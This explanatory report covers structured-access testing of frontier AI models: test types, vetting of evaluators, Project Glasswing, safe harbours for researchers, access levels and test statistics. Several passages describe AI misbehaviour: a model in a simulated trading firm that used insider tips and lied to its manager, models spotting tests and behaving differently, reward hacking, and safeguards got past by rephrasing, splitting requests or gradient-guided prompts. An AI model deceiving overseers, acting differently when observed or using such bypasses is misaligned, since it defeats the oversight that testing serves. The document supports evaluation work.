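# Structured-access testing of advanced AI models: who tests, with what access, how securely and under whose oversight

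## What a structured-access testing regime is

A structured-access testing regime is a set of rules and tools that lets selected outsiders examine an advanced AI model while the model stays with its developer or a custodian. The testers work through an online interface or at a controlled site, and they measure what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its protections hold up. These regimes began to form around 2023, when the United Kingdom set up a state body to test advanced AI, and most still rely on voluntary agreements. The European Union and several US states have started to write outside testing or auditing into law.

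### Models, weights and checkpoints

The models tested are frontier models, a loose label for the most capable general-purpose AI of the day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes today's models as neural networks, which are layers of small processing units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the output is wrong. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights.

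The weights are computer files. Anyone who copies them and has the hardware to run them has the model, and can retrain it to remove the developer's safety features. The developer cannot recall the copy. Some developers accept this and post their weights for anyone to download; these are called open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), through which other software sends text to the model and receives its output.

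Developers also save versions of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Outsiders who test a model before release usually test a checkpoint, so the released version may differ from the one they tested. The finished product differs further because developers add filters, web access and other software. For some tests, a developer supplies a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

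### Four kinds of test

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes four common kinds of test.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could enable large-scale harm if nothing held it back, for example by helping to develop a biological weapon or by automating cyberattacks. The simplest tests are sets of questions. In an early exercise, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested language models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in its report on third-party assessments that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology knowledge and give little evidence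 of the ability to make a weapon.

Propensity tests examine what a model tends to do, including when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Testers look for deception, sabotage or "reward hacking", which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, put a language model in charge of a simulated trading firm's portfolio. The model had information that insider trading is illegal, and then received messages about looming bankruptcy and a tip about a coming merger. It traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied when its simulated manager asked about inside information. The AI Safety Institute, which showed the experiment at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, cautioned that a single scenario cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen in real use. Good behaviour under test may not carry over to real use either, because models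 now more commonly distinguish tests from deployment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In a safeguard test, the tester tries to get past a model's protections and obtain harmful help that the model should refuse to give. When UK AISI and the company Faculty AI tested models from 2023 this way, they broke the safeguards immediately with basic prompting and in a couple of hours with more elaborate methods. Attacks have become harder since then, but users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

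The fourth kind, the human uplift test, compares how far people get on a harmful task using the model with how far they get using existing tools, such as a search engine. In UK AISI's first studies, the models and existing tools often supplied much the same information. Where the models had an advantage, it was in coaching and troubleshooting, but their frequent mistakes could leave a novice worse off.

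One kind of test cannot replace another. A model with a dangerous capability may still give ordinary users no uplift because its safeguards hold, but someone who stole the weights could remove those safeguards.

### Between open release and secrecy

The idea of structured access is older than the testing regimes. Around 2020, AI researchers were debating "publication norms", meaning how much of their code and which of their trained models to make public. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that this framing overlooked that a model is a tool as well as information people can inspect and copy. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. It should prevent the user from doing harm with the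 system, and from modifying or rebuilding the system to escape that restriction.

Rules on use do little if the user can download the model and retrain it. Shevlane therefore paired "use controls", which determine who may use the model and for what, with controls on modification and reproduction. His main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that approved customers reached through an API. OpenAI divided uses into those it considered generally safe, those it forbade and those it judged case by case. It could monitor what customers did and block those who broke the rules.

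Open release gives outside researchers all the access they could want, but it gives everyone else the same access. Shevlane argued that publishing only part of a model does not help much, because no amount of information is enough for good uses but too little for bad ones. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code that produces text, because its replies were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users could find a substitute online and get the full chatbot working.

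Choosing recipients carefully is not enough to prevent a model from leaking if each of them receives a copy. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Full secrecy avoids such leaks but leaves the developer as the only judge of its own model. Shevlane thought blanket secrecy was usually unnecessary. He suggested two ways for outsiders to study a model's inner workings while the developer kept the model private. They could send the developer an analysis tool to run and receive the results, or trusted researchers could use a deeper interface and promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model.

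*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what access outside researchers need, drawing on earlier research and interviews with AI researchers. Bucknall and Trager found that lack of access often limited research, but that the access needed varied greatly between research areas. They proposed a dedicated "research API" and a principle of minimal sufficient access, under which researchers get the access their study requires and no more.

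### Access for testing and access for use

A developer may use structured access to let selected customers use a powerful model before the general public, or to offer different users different tiers of access. It may also use structured access to let selected evaluators test the model. These two purposes are easy to confuse because customers and evaluators both go through vetting and may connect through the same API.

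Customers and safeguard testers need different permissions, however, because a customer should stay within the use controls and a safeguard tester's job is to break them. Ordinary commercial access also produces poor measurements. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guardrails on the public product can mask the upper limit of what the model can do, and that caps on the number of queries may prevent statistically sound results. People who probe a model without permission can also lose their access or face legal threats, which has prompted calls for a legal "safe harbour" for evaluators (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). An early-access programme for customers may well bring useful complaints to light, but it becomes a testing regime only if some participants have permission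 to attack the model and a way to report what they find.

### Four kinds of tester

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers "grade their own homework". Developers' staff know the model best and can see all of it, but they work under commercial pressure and, as Hurel and colleagues put it, may have blind spots.

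Many developers therefore invite outside evaluators, such as Apollo Research; METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own; and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum says these evaluators check the developer's own tests, apply different methods to the same safety claims, and supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. It sees this work as a complement to internal testing, not a replacement.

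Kalkar and colleagues observe that when a developer invites an outside evaluator, the developer controls the terms, whether it only grants access or also pays for the work. Developers' published safety policies support this observation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible". Most invited evaluators have so far tested checkpoints through an API, but a few have begun to work inside a developer's offices with employee-like access, which is called an embedded assessment.

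UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Government testers have no product to sell, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that independent evaluators are free of conflicts of interest even in choosing which risks to examine. But a government tester working under a voluntary agreement still depends on the developer for access and may have no say over what happens after testing. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute described itself as "not a regulator" and as a secondary check. It declined to certify any system as safe and left release decisions to the companies. The United States has since added the category "covered frontier model", which Executive Order 14409 reserves for models above a classified threshold of cyber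 capability.

A developer cannot, however, choose to do without an auditor whom the law requires. Illinois became the first US state to require audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The yearly audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028. Each developer will hire its own auditor, who will check whether the company has complied with the act and could do much of that work from documents and interviews. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to compulsory testing, since companies that sign it commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their models.

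### Why the depth of access is in dispute

Evaluators have black-box access when they can only send queries and read the output, grey-box access when they can see or adjust some of the model's internals, and white-box access when they can see and alter all of them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining these types of access with the information and time an evaluator receives.

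They argue for deeper access mainly because evaluators without it may miss dangers. An evaluator who sees only a model's output may conclude that the model lacks an ability that further training or a look at its internal activity would have revealed, and the developer may then release the model based on that result. Deeper access can also correct the opposite error, when a hurried evaluator overstates a risk.

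Each additional form of access gives the evaluator, or someone who steals the evaluator's password, more to misuse. The probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words help make measurements more precise, but an outsider can also use them to work out some details of the model's size and design. A helpful-only model lets evaluators see what the model can really do, but it would also help a criminal plan a cyberattack. The worst case is theft of the weights, which nobody can reverse.

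It is uncertain how likely these risks are. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that safeguards from other industries can manage most of the risk. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, map the dangers in more detail and acknowledge that some are hypothetical. LLaMA did leak after Meta gave outsiders access, but Meta had given them the model itself, which structured access is meant to avoid.

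The dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026, when *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) called it a tug-of-war between auditors who want more access and companies that cite trade secrets and privacy. In the paper's simulated audits, access to a model's internals mattered most for catching a developer that passed off false answers as the model's own. Additional queries and computing power helped more with measuring bias between two groups. These results suggest some room for compromise, since a developer could offer an auditor more queries instead of access to internals for audits where queries are more useful.

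### The parts of a regime

The designers of a testing regime must first decide who may test, because access to a model's internals is only as safe as the people who have it. They then decide what testers receive, which includes records and time as well as the model. They also need a procedure that runs from the first request to a report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocols or scope of testing, or on how to disclose results and act on them.

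Security has to protect the tester's questions as well as the developer's model, because a developer that knew the questions could prepare the model for the test. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential for this reason.

The last part is the institutions that can insist on a test or act on its result. Shevlane saw the need for them in 2022, when he responded to the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He argued that developers need not decide on access alone, because governments or independent civil society bodies could set the standards and require a minimum of access for outside researchers.

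## Deciding who may test a model

Developers usually decide which outsiders may examine a model, and for years they said little about how they chose. Kembery and Reed (2024) called these decisions ad hoc and opaque in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*. They noted that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

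One proposal is for each developer to publish a "Responsible Access Policy". The developer would draw up a grid with groups of users down one side, from governments to the general public, and kinds of access along the other, from a chat window to downloadable weights. In each square it would record whether the evidence supports giving that group that access. It would also commit in advance to the conditions for granting and withdrawing access.

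Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, called the wider field "model access governance". They divided an access decision into three parts: the group that gets access, the aspect of the model it can reach (such as outputs, weights or training data) and the style of access, meaning what the group may do with that aspect, such as inspect or retrain it. They conceded that little data existed for weighing the dangers of generous access against those of strict access, since most work on the subject dealt with theoretical risks and benefits.

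### What each group can find

Government institutes can test a model against secrets. Only people with clearance can check it against the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409, for instance. National institutes also know their own countries. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tests about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test material into Kiswahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

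Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research specialise in building tests, so they are the most likely to catch behaviour that appears only in long or elaborate scenarios, such as Apollo's simulated trading firm.

Academics can study questions that no client has asked and publish their methods for others to repeat. Independent red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) bring experience that a developer's staff may not have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) emphasizes the value of this variety, because developers' employees often come from different places and backgrounds than the people AI harms most. Both groups mostly work on models already on sale. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists faults that outsiders found after release, including safeguards that failed in less widely used languages and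 ways to remove safeguards through a developer's own retraining service. An artist who tested the image generator Midjourney found that it had a "visual plagiarism problem", which a cybersecurity firm would probably not have looked for.

Defenders of critical systems, such as banks and makers of operating systems, know their own software and can tell whether a flaw a model reports is real and worth fixing. Their work shows what a model can do outside a laboratory. But they are looking for faults in their software, and most have little reason to attack the model's safeguards.

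### From application to decision

The most detailed admission rules that developers publish are for cybersecurity defenders. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals versions of its models that refuse fewer security requests. The program does not cover testing the models, but a developer vetting an evaluator has to settle many of the same questions.

An administrator applies on behalf of an organisation through an online portal and supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. All applicants describe the work they want to do, and the checks depend on which of three tiers they request.

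| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

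Evidence of competence matters most from the second tier up. A firm that tests other companies' defences can show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and recent proof of work, such as a client reference. Applicants for the upper tiers also attest that they run background checks on staff and meet a list of security controls.

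The October 2026 text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons an organisation might not be admitted. Anthropic may be unable to confirm the applicant's identity, or it may fear that someone will divert the capability or that a government will compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic reviews every applicant for the top tier together with the US government.

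A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, and the same company judges the new application. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

OpenAI was initially more open than Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to its most powerful cybersecurity model, while OpenAI was adding tiers to a programme for verified users, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. By late 2026 the two companies' arrangements looked similar. OpenAI now has a Blue tier that individuals may apply for and a Red tier for approved organisations. Red organisations need further approval to use the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission.

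A financial stake in the developer matters more for an evaluator than for a customer, because the evaluator judges the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose any they hold. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and developer, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell to the company. Charnock and colleagues, writing about embedded assessments, say evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on the result. Rotating evaluators is another safeguard, though each new evaluator then has to learn the developer's systems.

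Someone other than the developer could vet evaluators. Under California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that show expertise, independence and documented methods. But as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the law does not oblige developers to use these organizations, so an approved evaluator could still have no model to test.

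### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It decided against a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners that would use the model to secure their own systems, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

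In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. It also gave a clearer idea of how it chose partners. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that an attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic listed "safety testers" among the groups it wanted to add next, which suggests that testing the model itself had so far been a minor part of the project.

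Ten days later the US government overrode the company's selection. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The order also covered Fable 5, a version for the general public with stronger safeguards. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

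According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. Partners that had passed every check lost Mythos 5 overnight because of a rule about nationality. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

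Anthropic then looked for ways to reach more defenders without letting them all instruct the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published in August, describes security products that run Mythos in the background. Customers receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot ask for an attack. These products are useful to a hospital but not much use to a safeguard tester, who has to prompt the model directly. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into its Specialized Access tier. Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the series, is open only to vetted defenders and life scientists.

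### Five questions for early access

Glasswing drew attention to how much rested on one company's judgement. In an article for Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, four employees of the telecoms company Comcast argued that developers should not make such decisions alone. They based their proposal on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the conventions under which a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker first and allows time for a repair. Comcast runs the kind of network that would benefit from early access, so it has an interest in the outcome. The four asked for a public process to settle five questions.

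The first question is who is eligible. In April Anthropic described the kind of organisation it had chosen for Glasswing but set no threshold, and it mentioned an application route only for maintainers of open-source software. Outsiders could learn much more from the criteria it published in October.

Aspen Digital also asks what participants must do in return. Glasswing partners were to share information with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. These duties are fairly loose, though the security requirements were firmer.

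Glasswing does well on the third question, how access grows. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, expanded to about 200, then provided finished outputs to a wider group and finally opened applications. This gave the first partners time to repair flaws before more people could look for them.

The remaining questions are who convenes the process and who defines the rules. For Glasswing, Anthropic mainly did both until the government stepped in. In April the company suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run the work in the medium term, but in October it was still running admissions, with the US government involved at the top tier. The article points to existing forums that could coordinate the process, such as groups convened by the US standards agency NIST.

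The authors warned that private selection would leave gaps, because no company knows all the technology that critical industries use. Anthropic described such gaps in June, when it said its first group had not represented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware well. The authors also warned that private selection would distort markets. The April announcement named one bank but gave its rivals no explanation of why Anthropic had chosen it.

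These questions suit defenders better than testers. They don't cover whether a participant may publish findings that the developer dislikes, which an evaluator must be able to do to be useful.

### Protection for uninvited researchers

Many researchers test models without applying for access, by opening an ordinary account and trying to make the model misbehave. Developers' terms of service generally forbid this. Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist who had found the plagiarism problem, without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

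They proposed two voluntary commitments. The first was a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Companies had already used the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, against security researchers. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days. The promise would not cover criminal liability, which only governments can waive.

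A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account. A trusted outside body, such as a university, would approve researchers in advance, or the company would offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Longpre and colleagues insisted that a company should not be the sole judge of a researcher's good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic each held that role under their own policies.

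More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that month in support of a safe harbour. After seeing a draft of the paper, OpenAI had already widened its protection for researchers to cover "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research, though the authors thought the scope was still unclear.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, launched a standard text called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards as well as tests of its general behaviour. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and, as CyberScoop reported, to support them if a third party brings a claim. Adoption is voluntary, according to HackerOne's documentation, so researchers have to check whether each system is covered.

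The developers' verification programmes do not fill the gap. An independent researcher can join Anthropic's lowest tier or OpenAI's Blue tier, but must still follow the company's usage policies. Invited evaluators can negotiate better terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluation agreement include a safe harbour that lists the protected activities and the circumstances in which protection would lapse.

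### Critics and dangerous capability

A developer that picks its own testers can exclude those it expects to embarrass it. It is hard to establish whether this happens often, because researcher programmes often did not tell applicants they had been rejected. Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants. They based this on informal conversations among people already doing such research and acknowledged that the sample was skewed.

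The argument against open admission is that it would let in attackers as well as critics. Anthropic wrote in June that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level cyber capability to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. If that was right, admitting anyone who claimed to be a researcher would have defeated the purpose of holding the model back.

This reply is convincing for a restricted model but much less so for one already on sale. Anyone can open an account and attack a public chatbot, so a ban on testing mainly deters people who follow the rules. Protection under a safe harbour also depends on the researcher's conduct, so a criminal who used the model to attack a hospital could not claim it. Developers therefore have little reason to refuse a safe harbour for their public models.

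Researchers who test restricted models need vetting, but the developer need not do all of it. Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities and non-profit organisations approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Each organisation would have its own access keys, so that requests could be traced to it. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might choose only a few such partners and avoid the more critical ones.

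Access also depends on geography. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries in Glasswing's June expansion, all with close ties to the United States and none in Africa or Latin America. Government selection would not necessarily widen the range of countries, since the June suspension was based on nationality and Executive Order 14409 has its own category of "trusted partners". RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a May meeting of about 40 experts called for involvement beyond Western institutions.

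Outsiders who are allowed to test a model may still depend on others to run the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The paper also studied twelve African evaluation projects, in which evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent.

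## Levels of access to the model and its records

Before testing starts, an evaluator and a developer have to agree on how the evaluator can access the model, which of the developer's records about it the evaluator will receive, and how much time the evaluator will have to use both. The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box, which describe access to the model, come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI and added "outside-the-box" access for records such as documentation, training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

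### What a tester can do at each depth

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, the model passes the text so far through its layers, and the units in each layer output numbers called activations. The last layer gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, or logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software uses these to pick a token, usually with some randomness. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A tester's level of access determines how much of this process they can see or change.

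A black-box tester can use a program to send thousands of prompts through an API. The taxonomy that Charnock and colleagues published in January 2026 counts several other operations as black-box, including comparing checkpoints and switching off filters, because the tester still sees only text. Filters are separate programs (classifiers) that block dangerous prompts before they reach the model and dangerous replies before they reach the user. Switching them off does not stop the model's own refusals, which come from training, so the tester may also need a helpful-only model.

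The tester may also read the model's raw reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but public products often show only a summary. The full text can help a tester tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused or held back.

Tests of these special versions do not replace tests of the finished product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence of how the audited system behaves in practice.

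A grey-box tester can read the logits or probabilities behind each token and change how the software chooses tokens. For example, the tester can adjust the temperature, which controls randomness. At zero, the model always produces the highest-scoring token. The tester can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples the tester supplies, which may bring out an ability that prompts alone did not. Charnock and colleagues also include in grey-box access some activations and the filters' results for each prompt and reply.

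With white-box access, a tester can read and alter any activation. Testers often set part of the network to zero to see how the model's behaviour changes. They also often train a probe, a small classifier that detects a pattern in the activations, such as one that appears when the model's output is false.

White-box access also covers gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the model would affect a chosen measure of error, called the loss. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training, but a tester can use them to attack the model, because they also indicate which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden reply more likely. Without gradients, the tester has to find those changes by trial and error. A tester who can fine-tune with a custom loss function decides what the extra training rewards and penalises.

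The boundaries between these levels are not standard. Casper and colleagues class all fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues do so only when it uses a custom loss. *Frontier AI Auditing* classes custom fine-tuning and helpful-only models as outside-the-box access, together with documents and source code. Charnock and colleagues include raw reasoning in their lowest access level, but Hurel and colleagues, who adopt the same levels, move it up to the second. A promise of "grey-box access" is therefore vague unless the agreement lists the permitted operations.

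Developers have mostly given outside testers only the lower levels of access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared what eight companies had disclosed. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai reported giving outside testers helpful-only or base models (a base model has not yet had safety training), and Google DeepMind reported switching off its filters. None listed access to model internals. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model as of January 2026.

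Some evaluators now consider this inadequate. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks for at least raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and models with reduced safeguards. Its main concern is evaluation awareness. A model may recognise a test and mention it in its reasoning. To find out whether this affects the model's behaviour, a tester can delete those sentences and let the model continue, but standard black-box access does not allow such editing. If the model recognises a test without writing about it, only the activations could reveal this.

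### What researchers said they needed

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers published since 2020 and interviewed 12 researchers to learn which kinds of access people used and which they lacked.

Five of the 15 papers on evaluation used models only through an API, compared with none of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works inside. One interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything". Fourteen of the interpretability papers used models built by the researchers' own organisations, and most of the others used open models.

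Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. Open models were often a poor substitute in 2023 because the abilities these researchers wanted to study appeared only in the largest closed models.

Missing information also undermined research. One author had explained a model's behaviour by assuming that the developer had trained it on human feedback. After publication, credible sources told the author that the developer had not done so, and the explanation no longer held.

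Bucknall and Trager's proposed research API would offer logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning and more information about each model. It would also keep old versions available, so that others could repeat experiments after a new release, and offer "families" of models that differ in only one respect, such as size. The survey is a limited guide to what evaluators need today. Its papers came from five AI organisations and from work that cited them, and the interviewees who found prompts and replies sufficient for evaluation were discussing 2023 models. Even then, some expected more capable models to require deeper access.

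### Records, time and the three access levels

The second dimension in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy, after access to the model, is information, which they divide into four kinds.

Information about training data suggests what a model may have learned. A developer might disclose only which topics it excluded and which "dual-use" topics it kept, meaning those with both harmless and harmful applications. A fuller disclosure would include the proportions of different kinds of data, the filtering method and a way to search the dataset.

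Deployment settings include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. An evaluator who has read it can tell whether the model failed to answer because it lacked the knowledge or because it was instructed not to. The settings also include the model's tools and its scaffolding, the software that lets it work through a task in many steps. Better scaffolding can raise performance considerably without any change to the model.

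A developer's internal test results help evaluators interpret their own findings. At the lowest level of disclosure, the developer only answers yes-or-no questions about those results. OpenAI, for instance, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could not check that assurance without seeing the results, which a developer would share only at the highest level of disclosure.

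The last kind is information about safeguards, which ranges from a list of protections to the exact thresholds at which filters act. These details help evaluators target weak points, but would help criminals do the same if leaked.

Time is the third dimension. Each of the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
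| Model | Black-box API, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, output probabilities, filter verdicts | All activations, gradients and logits; custom loss functions; direct access to filters |
| Training data | Topics excluded and included, subjects of safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents, methods of selection and filtering |
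| Deployment settings | System prompt, tools and permissions | Connections to tools and data, sampling settings | Design of the scaffolding |
| Internal tests | Statements about results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of protections, design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
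| Time | At least 20 business days | No fixed addition | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

They also suggest AL3 where technical tools can reliably protect the developer's secrets during white-box work.

The levels partly reflect what companies have been willing to do. For example, AL2 adds nothing on training data because no company appeared to have disclosed more than AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues worked from public information and expect to revise the levels. They designed the levels to help define "appropriate" in the EU's Code of Practice, and they consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today.

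Matching the level of access to the risk is difficult, however, because someone has to estimate how dangerous a model is before outside evaluators have examined it. A developer that underestimates the danger will offer AL1, which Charnock and colleagues say provides only basic assurance, and the evaluators will then be less likely to discover the mistake.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a tester runs a model 300 times and never sees it misbehave. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which an entirely clean series would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

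p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 clean runs the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, and after 3,000 as high as about 0.1%. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the calculation to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

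The true failure rate may be lower than the bound, or even zero. But a rate of 1 in 10,000 would matter in a popular product, since a service with a million requests a day would fail about 100 times daily.

A tester who accepts less confidence needs fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation, applies the same formula at 90% confidence and requires about 45 clean runs to exclude a failure rate of 5%. At 95% confidence, it would require 59.

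The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Ten questions asked 30 times each make 300 runs but cover only ten situations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found this problem in developers' published results, some of which count repeated attempts at a single task. It also notes that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer gives neither the number of trials nor its rounding rule.

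Asking a model many questions once each can miss harmful replies that it gives only rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

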